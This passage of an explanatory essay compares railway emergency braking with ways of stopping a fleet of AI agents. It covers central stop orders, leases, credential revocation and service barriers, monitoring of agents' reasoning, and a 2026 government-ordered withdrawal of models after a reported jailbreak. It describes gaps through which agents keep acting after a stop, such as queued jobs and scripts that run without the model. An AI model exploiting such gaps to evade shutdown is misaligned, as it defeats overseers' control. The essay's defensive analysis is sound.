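# Stopping a fleet of AI agents: should each unit halt on its own sensing or wait for a stop order?

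## How a long train makes an emergency stop, and what has to be stopped in an AI fleet

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, and using each result to choose the next action. An agent fleet is many such agents running at once on different machines, often started by one another. Sooner or later somebody needs to stop a fleet, perhaps because it is deleting the wrong records or an intruder has taken control of it. The command to stop is called a stop order. Each agent keeps working until the order reaches its machine and something on or near that machine acts on it.

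Freight railways met a version of this problem in the 1880s, when trains grew too long to brake well from the front. They put a device on every car that helps spread the emergency signal. It is about half right to say that each car brakes for itself, as people sometimes do before asking why AI agents shouldn't do the same, but the part that is wrong matters a good deal for software. No published design appears to borrow the railway device for AI agents, so this section builds the comparison from the parts of each system, starting with the brake.

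### A brake that goes on when the pressure falls

An air line called the brake pipe runs the length of a freight train, with flexible hoses joining it between cars. A compressor on the locomotive fills it. Each car also carries a tank of compressed air (the auxiliary reservoir), a brake cylinder whose piston presses the brake shoes against the wheels, and a control valve that connects the tank and the cylinder with the pipe. Early control valves were called triple valves.

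Westinghouse, in *Fluid-Pressure Automatic-Brake Mechanism*, his US patent of March 1887, goes through the working cycle, and the principle has not changed since:

1. *Charging.* The pipe holds air at 65 to 75 pounds per square inch, or psi. (Ninety is typical on freight trains now.) That pressure pushes a piston inside the control valve to one end of its travel, which uncovers a small groove. Air passes through the groove into the car's tank until tank and pipe match. Meanwhile the brake cylinder stands open to the atmosphere, so the brakes are off.
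2. *Applying.* The engineer, who drives the train, lets some air out of the pipe. The tank now has the higher pressure, and the difference drives the piston the other way. This movement shuts the groove, closes the cylinder's exhaust, and opens a passage from the tank to the cylinder. The brakes go on.
3. *Holding.* The tank's pressure falls as its air expands into the cylinder. Once it drops slightly below the pressure in the pipe, the piston moves back a little and cuts off the flow. The brake holds, with a force in proportion to the drop that the engineer made.
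4. *Releasing.* The engineer feeds air back into the pipe. The piston returns to where it started, the cylinder empties, and the tank refills.

A pressure difference of only about 1.5 psi moves a control valve, according to *Very Long Trains*, a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration (Swamy, Booth and Prabhakaran, 2024).

The force that stops each car comes from the car's own tank, so the locomotive doesn't have to send power down the train during a stop. The pipe carries the signal to brake.

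The signal to brake is a loss of pressure. In Westinghouse's first brake, of 1868, the engineer applied the brakes by admitting air to the pipe, so a burst hose left every car behind it without brakes. The automatic brake reversed this, so if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the pipe empties and every car brakes.

### Slow drops and fast drops

Engineers make two kinds of stop. Western Pacific Railroad Museum's *Air Brake Principles and Specific Equipment* (1974), a reprinted training manual for locomotive crews, gives figures for a pipe charged to 90 psi. For an ordinary or "service" application, the engineer lowers the pipe pressure by a chosen amount, from 6 or 8 psi up to 26. After a 26 psi reduction, the tank and the cylinder are at the same pressure, about 64 psi, and further service reductions only waste air. An emergency application rapidly lowers the pipe pressure to zero.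 It also draws on a second tank on each car, which brings the cylinder pressure to about 77 psi. The engineer controls the size of a service application throughout but can't control an emergency application once it starts, and the valves stay in their emergency position for at least a minute.

Ordinary and emergency braking both begin with falling pressure in the same pipe, but they differ in how fast it falls. Carlson (1990), in *Undesired Emergency Brake Applications*, a report for the Association of American Railroads, describes how a standard freight valve responds to a fall in pressure. The valve contains a piston with brake-pipe air above it and a small closed chamber of air below. The chamber connects with the pipe only through a hole 0.02 inches across, so when the pipe's pressure falls, the chamber's pressure lags behind. The difference lifts the piston partway, opening a somewhat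 larger hole through which the chamber bleeds to the atmosphere.

In a service application, the pipe normally loses less than 5 psi a second, and rarely more than 9. The chamber can bleed at that rate, so the piston floats in its middle position and nothing further happens. If the pipe's pressure falls at a rate *s* that exceeds *b*, the fastest rate at which the chamber can bleed, the pressure difference across the piston grows by roughly (*s* − *b*) each second until the piston reaches the top of its travel. (This ignores friction and treats *b* as constant.) There the piston opens a port that sends the chamber's air to a vent valve, which dumps the rest of the pipe's air at that car.

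So the mechanism compares the pressure now with the pressure a moment ago. The total loss hardly enters into it. A pipe can lose 20 psi gently and produce a firm service stop, while a much smaller loss, if it is abrupt enough, sends the car into emergency. (A hard jolt between cars can produce such a loss with nothing wrong, and unwanted emergency stops have troubled railways for decades.)

### One outlet for fifty cars

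Before 1887, the automatic brake had no local venting, the release of pipe air at each car. Pressure fell only as air left through one opening on the engine. Westinghouse thought this was quick enough for short trains, but it was slow on the trains of thirty to fifty cars that had become common in freight service, because all the air that had to leave the pipe "must travel from the rear of the train" to that opening.

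The pressure drop was slow to travel, and it also became more gradual on the way. Pressure fell steeply near the engine, but friction in the pipe and the volume of air still waiting to leave made the fall more gradual for the cars behind. A simulation from the University of New Hampshire, printed as an appendix to Carlson's report, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. When one car in the middle of a 101-car train is jolted, a pressure pulse travels outward along the pipe at roughly the speed of sound, shrinking as it goes. A valve that responds to the rate of a drop may not respond to a gradual one as it would to a steep one. According to Wikiwand's *Railway air brake*, if a hose burst at the front of a hundred-car train with no local venting, the likely result is that many cars farther back might not go into emergency at all.

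Uneven braking also causes damage. The couplings between freight cars have some play in them. When the front cars brake and the rear cars do not, the rear cars run forward, take up the play, and slam into the front ones, one after another, which is called run-in. According to the New Hampshire researchers, a car in a run-in can momentarily decelerate at twice the force of gravity or more. The Western Pacific Railroad Museum manual attributes the severe slack action of early automatic brakes to this uneven braking, which occurred because air left the pipe only at the engineer's valve.

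Westinghouse's patent added a second stage to the control valve for emergencies and left ordinary stops unchanged. In an emergency, the engineer suddenly reduced the pressure at the front of the pipe by about 20 psi. The sharp drop pushed the first car's piston past its usual stopping point, against a spring, to the end of its travel. This uncovered a new port, which let air rush out of the pipe at that car. The escaping air caused another sharp drop at the next car's valve, which did the same for the car after it. Westinghouse wrote that a fifty-car train now had, in practice, "fifty openings" to release air from the pipe instead of one.

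He also sent the escaping air into the brake cylinder, where it supplied about 25 psi before the car's own tank added the rest. Later valves, including the one Carlson describes, vent it to the atmosphere instead. Manufacturers have since built a gentler version of the same mechanism into service braking, in which each valve takes a little air from the pipe, which helps trigger the valve behind it.

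### The Burlington trials

Westinghouse had a commercial reason to hurry, because hardly any American freight trains had continuous brakes in 1885 and the Master Car Builders' Association wanted to find a brake worth adopting. The association held trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886. Westinghouse's older automatic brake did well in ordinary stops, but in an emergency the fiftieth brake on a fifty-car train took about twenty seconds to come on. The shocks were so violent that the committee declined to recommend any of the competing brakes.

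He came back in May 1887 with the quick-action valve, which cut those twenty seconds to about six. The trains stopped in a shorter distance, but the shocks got worse. At least one stop threw observers down the length of the rear car, and at least one of them broke a leg.

Why would a faster signal make the bunching worse? While the front of a train is braking and the rear is not, the difference in speed between them grows roughly as

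speed difference = deceleration of the front × delay before the rear brakes.

Quick action cut the delay by more than two-thirds. But it also made each brake much stronger and quicker to fill, and the extra force more than offset the benefit of the shorter delay.

The electrically operated brakes at the same trials avoided this trouble because a wire could open valves along the whole train at once. Westinghouse had brought a version as a fallback, with electric vent valves at four points in the train. When engineers in Sydney discussed Norman Selfe's paper *Railway Brakes*, a Professor Warren reviewed the Burlington results. The rival Carpenter brake, with electrically worked valves, had stopped thirty-three loaded and seventeen empty cars from twenty miles an hour in 172 feet. When air alone worked the valves, the train ran three times as far before stopping, and the shock in the rear car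 was still considerable. Warren concluded that the brakes should go on "as nearly as possible at the same instant" on every car. But he wanted to do this with air, because he expected electricity to be unreliable in the hands of ordinary drivers.

In the last stop of the trials, a broken wire disabled the Carpenter brake. The committee nonetheless reported that the best brake for long freight trains would use air for its force and electricity to work its valves. Westinghouse disagreed, as much because of maintenance as because of the wires. Freight cars travel all over the continent and stand for weeks on remote sidings, and no one person looks after them.

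Within months he had reworked the valve, widened the pipe from an inch to an inch and a quarter, and cut the delay at the last car to about two and a half seconds. An empty fifty-car train going twenty miles an hour now stopped within 200 feet, without a shock. In 1888 the committee accepted that air alone could apply the brakes on fifty cars at practically the same time. A later Australian paper, also titled *Railway Brakes*, has a similar figure from trials at Penrith in 1891, where forty-eight wagons had their brakes fully on in two and one-third seconds.

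It would be a mistake to take Burlington as proof that local relaying beats a central signal. The central signal was faster and smoother. It lost because air became *good enough* and the electrical gear of 1887 could not survive life on a freight car. (Electronically controlled brakes have since reopened the question.)

### Two hundred valves on ten thousand feet of pipe

Swamy and colleagues analysed tests on a rack of up to 200 control valves, with fifty feet of pipe between each valve and the next, for a total of up to 10,000 feet, or not quite two miles. They found that, with local venting, an emergency application took roughly twice as long to run from the first valve to the last with 200 cars as with 100.

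For a speed, Carlson reckons that an emergency takes about nine seconds to travel a 7,000-foot train, or roughly 780 feet a second. At that speed the last car on the long rack would wait

10,000 feet ÷ 780 feet per second ≈ 13 seconds.

Other published speeds for freight valves run a little above 900 feet a second, which would make it eleven.

There is no modern measurement without local venting, so the comparison has to be rough. The closest figure comes from Burlington in 1886, where the fiftieth brake took twenty seconds. At the same pace, 200 cars would need eighty. That is probably an underestimate, because friction slows the air leaving a long pipe, and doubling the pipe's length more than doubles the wait. (In the rack tests, recharging took about three times as long on 200 cars as on 100, and Swamy and colleagues suspected pipe friction.) If the time grew with the square of the length,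 the last car would wait more than five minutes. However, the 1886 pipe was narrower than today's, which made the old brake slower. A rough estimate is therefore between one minute and several, compared with thirteen seconds with local venting. Many of the rear cars would probably then make only a service application, because the pressure drop that reached them would be too gentle for an emergency one.

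If every valve vents locally and sends out a new pressure drop, each fifty-foot leg should take about the same time, and the total should rise steadily with the number of cars. The rack tests fit this pattern. Leakage also made very little difference to the emergency time, as one would expect if the signal starts afresh at every car.

Local venting still leaves a delay of thirteen seconds. Sound travels through air at about 1,100 feet a second, so a pressure signal needs some nine seconds to cover 10,000 feet of pipe whatever the valves do. The last car has to wait for the pressure drop to reach it, like every other car, and venting keeps the drop sharp along the way. The popular description is wrong to suggest that venting lets the last car brake before the drop arrives. Removing the wait would take a different kind of signal. The National Academies pointed out that the US Department of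 Transportation's modelling of electronically controlled brakes assumed that every car begins to brake at the same moment, with no time allowed for the signal to arrive.

The brake signal can also reach every car well before the brakes take hold. In the rack tests, the signal for a light service application reached the two-hundredth car in 14 or 15 seconds. In a full service application, with the flow of air into the brake pipe at the legal limit for leakage, the average brake cylinder took about 58 seconds to reach 55 psi, compared with about 31 seconds on 100 cars.

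### What the valve responds to, and what it does not

Many things can trigger a train's emergency brakes. The Western Pacific Railroad Museum manual lists the engineer's brake valve, a separate emergency valve in the cab, another in the caboose at the rear, a burst or uncoupled hose, a train that has come apart, and a cock that somebody opened too quickly. It also lists the "dynamiter", a defective control valve that sticks in its emergency position and sets off every other valve on the train. The pressure drop can start at any car and travel in either direction.

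All of these make the air pressure fall fast, and the next valve along responds to that drop whatever the cause. A truck stuck on a level crossing or a fire in the next car does not change the pressure in the brake pipe until a person opens a valve or something breaks.

This is the point on which the whole comparison with AI turns. **The control valve senses the stop signal and regenerates it. It does not detect the hazard.**

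Railways did try putting hazard detection on the car. For a time, the complete set of automatic brake equipment for passenger cars included a derailment trip, a rod hanging close to the track with a crossbar that would strike the rail if the wheels came off and so open the brake pipe. Loose objects on the line also set it off, and some of the resulting emergency stops came at inconvenient or even dangerous moments. Railways gave up the device but kept local venting.

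Railways distinguished between relaying a stop order and detecting a danger. Freight cars repeat an order that has already started somewhere, while the derailment trip acted on a danger it detected itself. The proposal to "let each agent stop itself, as freight cars do" confuses the two.

### The parts of an agent fleet

In an invented example of a fleet that might need stopping, a retailer has a backlog of 40,000 complaints. It runs an orchestrator, a program that starts other agents and gives them tasks. The orchestrator divides the complaints among 200 sub-agents, which it starts on rented machines in several countries. Each sub-agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, and either pays a refund or writes to the customer. A few start their own helpers for awkward cases.

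To pay a refund, a sub-agent needs a credential, the digital key or token that lets it use the payment service. Its request passes through a gateway, a checkpoint that admits or refuses an agent's calls to a tool or service. If the gateway admits the call, the payment service sends the money. That payment is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent that the agent can't undo alone. An email sent to a customer is also an effect, but a draft saved on the agent's own machine is not.

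Now somebody in the finance department notices that refunds are going to the wrong accounts and gives a stop order. What exactly has to stop? The obvious target is the orchestrator, and stopping it does prevent new sub-agents from starting on its account. But the 200 already running hold their tasks and their credentials, and unless the designer has tied them to the orchestrator they will carry on without it, helpers included. It is a bit like uncoupling the locomotive from a train that has no automatic brake. Stopping the fleet properly means acting at one or more of these places as well:

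- on each machine, by ending the sub-agent's process;
- at the gateway, by refusing the sub-agent's calls;
- at the service that issues credentials, by revocation, which means withdrawing a credential before it would have expired.

Each of these methods has gaps. Ending a process does not cancel a payment request it has already sent. A gateway can block only the calls that pass through it. A revoked credential still works with any service that keeps accepting it without rechecking.

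Some of the brake's parts have fair counterparts in an AI fleet. The tank on each car corresponds to a means of stopping already in place beside each agent, so only a signal has to travel. The control valve would correspond to a small supervising program on the same machine that can end the agent's process or cut its network connection. This program should be separate from the language model, as the valve is separate from the freight. If the "valve" is only an instruction in the model's prompt to halt when asked, stopping depends on the component that may have gone wrong.

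A fleet resembles a train less closely in its layout. A train is a single line of cars whose number and order the crew knows, and a valve that vents its own stretch of pipe automatically signals both neighbours. A fleet branches because agents, unlike freight cars, can start other agents. Its membership changes from minute to minute, and a sub-agent may have no record of which others exist.

### Three things people mean by halting locally

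With these parts in view, "each unit should halt locally" turns out to cover three quite different arrangements.

One is passing on an order. A unit that receives a stop order halts and forwards the order to every unit it started or can reach. Somebody with authority still has to give the order, but each unit repeats it locally, much as a control valve on a train passes on an emergency stop by venting air locally.

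Another way to stop a fleet is to give each unit a lease, which is permission to run that ends at a set time unless it is renewed. Renewal might depend on a heartbeat, a signed message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still running and still authorises its agents. If the renewals stop, the unit halts when its lease expires, even if no stop order reaches it. Railways use the same principle in the pedal that an engineer must keep pressed down to prevent the brakes from applying automatically. The brake pipe also works this way, because every brake pipe leaks a little. If the locomotive stops feeding air in, the pressure falls until the brakes apply. The old limit on leakage was 5 psi a minute, and the valves respond to a drop of about 1.5 psi, so a train at the limit would in theory start to brake after about eighteen seconds.

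In the remaining arrangement, a unit halts when it detects a danger itself, as a train does with a derailment trip. For example, a sub-agent halts when it, or a monitor beside it, detects that eleven refunds in a row have gone to the same account. It doesn't wait for a stop order or for its permission to lapse.

| What "halting locally" can mean | What triggers the halt | Railway counterpart | If the link to the centre breaks |
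|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on an order | A stop order from the centre or from another unit | Control valve with local venting | The unit keeps running, unless the order arrives by another route |
| Halting when renewal stops | No renewal before the permission ends | Leaking brake pipe with no air supply; the engineer's pedal | The unit halts when its permission ends |
| Halting on a danger it detects | The unit's own readings, or those of a monitor beside it | Derailment trip | No change: the unit halts if it detects something, and otherwise runs on |

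The last column could mislead a designer who copies the railway too quickly. On a train, the same mechanism passes on a stop order and halts the train when the air supply fails, because the stop signal is a loss of pressure and anything that cuts the pipe causes one. Most software stop orders have to arrive to take effect, so when a network link breaks, the agents on the far side go on paying refunds. Relaying alone therefore copies the air brake's speed but not its ability to stop the train when a hose bursts. To get both, a designer has to add leases or something like them.

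### Counting what happens after the order

The simplest measure of what a slow stop costs is a multiplication:

**actions taken after a stop order = actions per second × seconds of delay**

Suppose each of the retailer's 200 sub-agents takes one action every two seconds, so the fleet takes 100 actions a second. If every sub-agent kept going for thirteen seconds after the order, the delay of the last car on the 200-car rack, the fleet would take 1,300 more actions. If they kept going for eighty seconds, the rough estimate for a train without local venting, it would take 8,000. Most of these would be harmless lookups, but if one in twenty is a refund, the fleet would issue 65 refunds after the order in the first case and 400 in the second.

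Units rarely share one delay, so a more careful estimate multiplies each unit's rate by its own delay and adds the results. If the delay rises evenly from zero at the nearest sub-agent to thirteen seconds at the farthest, the average is six and a half seconds and the total falls to 650 actions. But a single sub-agent that misses the order and runs for another hour takes 1,800 actions, nearly three times that total. The formula assumes a steady rate, so its result is too low if sub-agents keep starting helpers during the delay.

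"Delay" here means the time from when somebody with authority gives the stop order to when a unit takes its last action. It includes the time the order spends travelling, any wait in a queue, and the time the machine, gateway or credential service takes to enforce it. It does not include the time before the order, when the refunds were already going astray and nobody had noticed. Damage builds up at the same rate during that period, which may well last much longer.

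The three kinds of local halt affect different parts of this timeline. Passing on an order can shorten only the time the order takes to travel. A lease caps the whole delay, provided that renewals stop when the order goes out and something enforces the expiry. A unit with thirty seconds of permission left can then run for at most thirty seconds more. Only a unit that halts on a danger it detects can stop before anyone has given an order.

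## The case for one stop order from the centre

Suppose each of the retailer's 200 sub-agents sends one refund to the same bank account. Each refund looks ordinary to the sub-agent that pays it, and only somebody with the full list of payments can see that all 200 are going to one place. Much of the case for a central stop rests on examples like this, where the alarming pattern is visible only across the whole fleet.

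The centre also has the authority to halt the fleet. A halt leaves thousands of customers waiting, and the head of finance can weigh that against the missing money and take responsibility for the decision.

A central stop order can also be timed to avoid leaving a task half done. Suppose one sub-agent cancels a customer's store credit and another pays out the same sum in cash. If a halt falls between the two steps, the customer loses the credit and gets nothing. Somebody who can see both steps can order the stop before the first or after the second, while two sub-agents that halt independently would get the timing right only by luck.

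A central program can also message each agent directly, so a computer network does not need to relay a stop order the way a brake pipe does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note this advantage in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, when they consider how many narrow agents working together might add up to a generally capable system. A coordinating agent could in principle deal with every participant itself, without layers of management. They are discussing shared work, but a stop order could take the same route. They also warn that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome, and that "centralised oversight may not be possible".

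A centre can message any agent on its list in a fraction of a second, but it can't message an agent that isn't listed. A central stop can therefore halt the whole fleet only if the list includes every sub-agent, every helper that a sub-agent started, and every job that either of them left with another service.

### Refusing the next model call

The centre can stop many agents without a list of them. Their language model runs on its developer's servers, and each agent, a program running elsewhere, has to call the model before every action. If the developer refuses the call, the agent doesn't receive a next action.

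Once the refusals begin, each of the retailer's sub-agents can finish only its current action. That allows at most 200 further actions, or about ten refunds if one action in twenty is a refund. Refusals also stop helpers that the orchestrator has no record of, provided they call the same model. But a script that a sub-agent has already started can keep running without calling the model, so one that pays 5,000 refunds in a loop would pay them all.

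Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes some central stops that companies have recently built. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. At OpenAI, a monitoring system reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, the retailer's sub-agents could get through all 40,000 complaints, which would take about twenty minutes at 100 actions a second and three actions per complaint. OpenAI wants to make the shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

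A developer can't stop a fleet by refusing its calls to the model if the model runs on the user's own machines. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a fleet. The calls then stay on the user's machines, so the developer never receives them and may not know that the fleet exists. The user is the centre of that fleet and can still stop it, unless an intruder has taken control of the machines, but an outside authority can't.

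The only remaining places to stop the fleet from outside are the services it acts on, such as the bank or the email provider, and the hardware it runs on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. That would restore a central switch, but the countries with access to AI chips would have to agree to build it into all of them.

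### A wire to every car

The Burlington committee's first preference was air brakes with electrically operated valves. American freight railways returned to that idea in the 2000s, when BNSF and Norfolk Southern asked to run pilot trains with electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes. With these brakes, the locomotive sends an electronic command to every car at once.

In 2015 the US Department of Transportation required ECP brakes on trains of seventy or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid travelling above 30 miles an hour. The railways objected to the cost. Congress told the department to test the brakes again and asked the National Academies to review the results.

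The most useful of the new results are two delays. On a test rack in Watertown, New York, the department's testers vented the brake pipe as if a hose had parted. With ordinary air brakes, the nearest car began to brake after 0.17 seconds, and the pressure drop then ran along the pipe at about 950 feet a second. With ECP brakes, every car began after 0.67 seconds. The electronic signal therefore starts half a second behind, and in that time the pressure drop covers

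0.5 seconds × 950 feet per second = 475 feet,

or nine to ten cars at fifty feet each. Air is quicker for those cars and the wire is quicker for all the others. If the electronic delay stays the same on a longer train, the last car of a 10,000-foot train starts braking after 0.67 seconds by wire and about 10.7 by air. "Overlay" equipment, which adds the electronics to an ordinary air brake, gets the better of the two. The cars near the break begin to brake by air while the electronic command is still on its way.

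To test whether those ten seconds make accidents less severe, the department's contractor simulated a 100-car train derailing at the front at 40 miles an hour, eighteen times for each type of brake. The table's middle column covers the equipment such trains already had, a radio link that also vents the pipe from the rear after about two seconds.

| | ECP overlay | Air brakes with radio link to the rear | Air brakes alone |
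|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars derailed | 21.0 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Fewest and most in any run | 12 and 28 | 14 and 39 | 8 and 45 |
| Likely number of punctured cars | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

ECP brakes result in only about one fewer punctured car than the equipment already in use, and the runs vary a good deal. The department's earlier model, which left out the electronic delay, put ECP's advantage over ordinary air brakes at 35 per cent. Including the measured delays reduced it to 25 per cent.

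The National Academies committee didn't trust the model enough to accept even that. It had asked the department to reproduce a reasonably large number of real derailments but received only one, at Aliceville, Alabama. That train came off a raised embankment, but the model treats all ground as flat. The committee said it was "unable to make a conclusive statement" about how ECP brakes perform in an emergency compared with the other brakes.

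The requirement never took effect. It would have begun in 2021 for the most dangerous cargoes and in 2023 for the rest, but the department withdrew it in September 2018. PHMSA, the department's agency for hazardous cargo, explained in the withdrawal rule, *Hazardous Materials* (2018), that the costs exceeded the benefits in every scenario. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the brakes, they would cost between $295 million and $524 million over twenty years and bring benefits of $132 million to $279 million, depending on how much oil went by rail.

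The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, also complains in its *ECP Brakes Fact Sheet* (2023) of significant failure rates and slow repairs, though it had opposed the rule. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) still holds that ECP can improve safety and braking, but it names the requirement that freight cars be interchangeable as one obstacle. Freight cars pass from one railway's trains to another's, and every car and controlling locomotive in an ECP train needs the equipment.

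So the timing tests support the central signal, but the accident figures don't settle how valuable it is. The cost of fitting a receiver to everything that had to respond limited its adoption. An AI fleet has the same difficulty, because some of the services that have to respond belong to other companies.

### A refund that goes out after everything has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, work out what a central stop must do before anyone can truthfully report that it worked. They start from a case in which the usual signs of success are all present and the fleet still acts. In the retailer's terms, it runs like this:

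1. With the finance department's permission, a sub-agent asks the payment service to reserve $80 for a customer. It also puts a job in a queue, to be picked up by a worker program on another machine, which will complete the payment.
2. Finance orders a stop, and the task system acknowledges the cancellation.
3. The controller revokes the sub-agent's token.
4. The sub-agent's process exits.
5. The worker takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a payment.

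Steps 2 to 4 all worked correctly. The acknowledgement applied to a task, the revocation to one token and the exit to one process. The queue had accepted the job before any of these steps.

Killing the worker would also stop its legitimate work for the warehouse, which it does under a separate permission. But leaving it running isn't safe, since it would keep acting on the permission that finance has withdrawn.

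Zhu and Wang therefore apply the stop to the permission. Every grant of authority has a version number, so finance's grant might be on version 7, for example. The stop has three parts.

In a durable cut, a central ledger records that version 7 has ended and moves on to version 8. The record survives crashes, and nothing can bring version 7 back. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to issue a credential, delegate a task or widen a permission. The cut does not affect agents that already hold permissions under version 7.

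Every service that can produce an effect receives notice of the cut and writes a barrier into its own log. It refuses any version 7 request that arrives after the barrier. It issues a signed receipt for every version 7 request it accepted before the barrier, except those already closed when the cut came. Each service uses the order of entries in its own log to determine what came before or after the barrier, so the services don't need synchronized clocks.

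**An account of messages in transit.** Suppose the queue reports that it has nothing waiting and then the payment service reports the same. Both reports can be true while a message is travelling between them. So every handoff carries a unique token, and the cut freezes the list of tokens outstanding at that moment. Each token has to end in one of three ways: a service covered by the stop accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that something enforces. If *T* is the frozen list, *S* the tokens that senders report and *R* the tokens that receivers account for, the books balance only when

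*S* = *T* = *R*.

The comparison goes token by token. Totals would not do, because one lost message and one duplicated message would cancel out.

The shared worker may continue a job only if the warehouse's permission alone is enough for it, and only after the system has switched the job to that permission in a single recorded step. A job that needs both permissions stops when finance's permission ends.

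The centre therefore chooses one moment for the cut, and each service's barrier goes up a little later, so the fleet doesn't stop all at once. If the payment service's barrier goes up three seconds after the cut and the fleet is paying five refunds a second, fifteen refunds still get through. But finance has a receipt for each one and knows which payments to chase.

A verifier that is separate from the controller then gives one of three verdicts:

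- *Quiescent* means that every barrier is up, every token accounted for, and the old permission has no remaining path to a new effect.
- *Not-Quiescent* means that the verifier has found something still live, such as an open job or an unmatched token.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

Known live work takes priority, so a fleet with one open job and ten silent services is Not-Quiescent. A Quiescent verdict doesn't mean that every process has exited, and it doesn't recover money already gone.

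Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on seventeen cases. In the main cases, a worker process schedules an effect, acknowledges a cancellation, and then tries to carry out the effect anyway. The late effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and again with a cut but no barrier. With a cut and a barrier, the service refused it in both cases. The service also refused in one case where the ledger had restarted and in another where a program was working from an out-of-date copy. Two cases with missing evidence came out as Indeterminate. All seventeen outcomes matched the expected ones. A separately written checker produced the same result for all seventeen and rejected all forty-four records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

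The whole test ran locally, though, on dummy effects, with no outside payment service or network. It is good evidence that the barrier, rather than cancellation, does the stopping. The test could not show how many real services would install such a barrier or how quickly it would go up. Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly reports Quiescent, but the proof assumes a complete list of the services the fleet can reach and a barrier on every route to an effect, which is like assuming a train in which every car has the electronics.

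### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". For a fleet, this supports a stop order from the centre, because a sub-agent can halt itself but can't tell whether the other half of its transaction went through. However, Perez notes that the Act leaves open who may stop the system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state.

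A real central stop came in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. According to *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026), Amazon then raised concerns with US officials about a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards.

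An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That deadline had passed when the written order arrived, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the phone call and a little over four and a half hours after the written order.

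Nearly half of the nine hours passed before there was a written order. The case for a central stop order tends to assume that everyone knows who is in charge. Here the government claimed the authority to stop the models, Anthropic had the means, and they disagreed. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute and thought this order fell short of that.

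Once Anthropic acted, the stop reached agents in the middle of their work. In *Tech Things*, a software newsletter, theahura (2026) describes building a small browser game with an agent when it reported that its model no longer existed. theahura suspected a login problem or a usage limit, tried to reach the model by a different route, and had started looking for a fault in the team's own agent software when a friend explained that the government had banned Fable. The stop had looked like a breakdown, which people naturally try to work round. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an agent set up to switch models after an error could have carried on with the same task.

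The order was narrower than the stop. It covered foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, as Perez explains, so it could be sure of excluding foreign nationals only by excluding everyone. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

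This repeats the shared worker case on a much larger scale. Anthropic could shut off every call at once, but it lacked the records to identify which calls to leave alone. A central stop can be only as selective as the centre's records allow, and when they fall short, the centre has to stop either too much or too little.

It is also hard to call this a halt in a safe state. Anthropic itself used the word "abruptly" to describe the disabling, and agents' half-finished tasks were left incomplete. The restart was more orderly. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that the government had been shown, and access returned in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

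### Units that the order cannot reach

A central order can block the actions of units that never receive it if the barriers are at the services rather than at the agents. This weakens the usual objection that a central order can't stop a unit on the far side of a broken link. Suppose head office loses contact with a data centre in Singapore where forty of the sub-agents are running. If head office can still reach the payment service, it can put the barrier up there, and the service will refuse the forty sub-agents' refunds. If the sub-agents have lost the payment service as well, they can't pay anybody, and the barrier will be in place when the link returns.

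The hard case is a break that cuts the centre off from the sub-agents and a service they can still use. A service that is reachable but offers no barrier, no expiry, no receipt and no way to ask about pending work is just as bad. Zhu and Wang show that nobody outside such a service can do more than guess, because it can look identical with or without a payment pending. Their answer is to report the stop as Indeterminate until evidence arrives. A timeout, a majority vote among the services or an agent's own assurance that it has stopped is not enough to change the verdict to Quiescent.

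That is more useful than a green light that only means "cancellation acknowledged". An operator who knows that 160 sub-agents can do no more harm, and that the other forty are unaccounted for, can phone the data centre. But the verdict doesn't slow the forty down, whereas a break in a freight train's brake pipe automatically puts the brakes on at both sides of the break. At the fleet's usual rate, the forty together pay one refund a second, or 3,600 for every hour that the link is out, and Zhu and Wang leave the response in the meantime to the operator's policy.

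## The case for having each unit pass the stop order on

Relaying is the closest counterpart of local venting. Every unit forwards the stop order as it halts, so no single path has to reach them all. Suppose head office has lost its link to the forty sub-agents in Singapore, but both can still reach a warehouse in Rotterdam. A machine in Rotterdam could then forward the order to Singapore.

The relaying has to be the job of the supervising program beside each agent, because a halted agent can't keep forwarding the order.

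### How Xerox's servers spread the news

Computer scientists call this sort of relaying a gossip protocol, or an epidemic one. In the 1980s Xerox kept copies of a company directory on several hundred servers around the world, and a change made at one server had to reach all the others. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, a paper first presented in 1987, compared three ways of doing it:

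- *Direct mail.* The server with the change sends it to every other server it knows of. This is quick, but some messages get lost and the sender's list may be incomplete.
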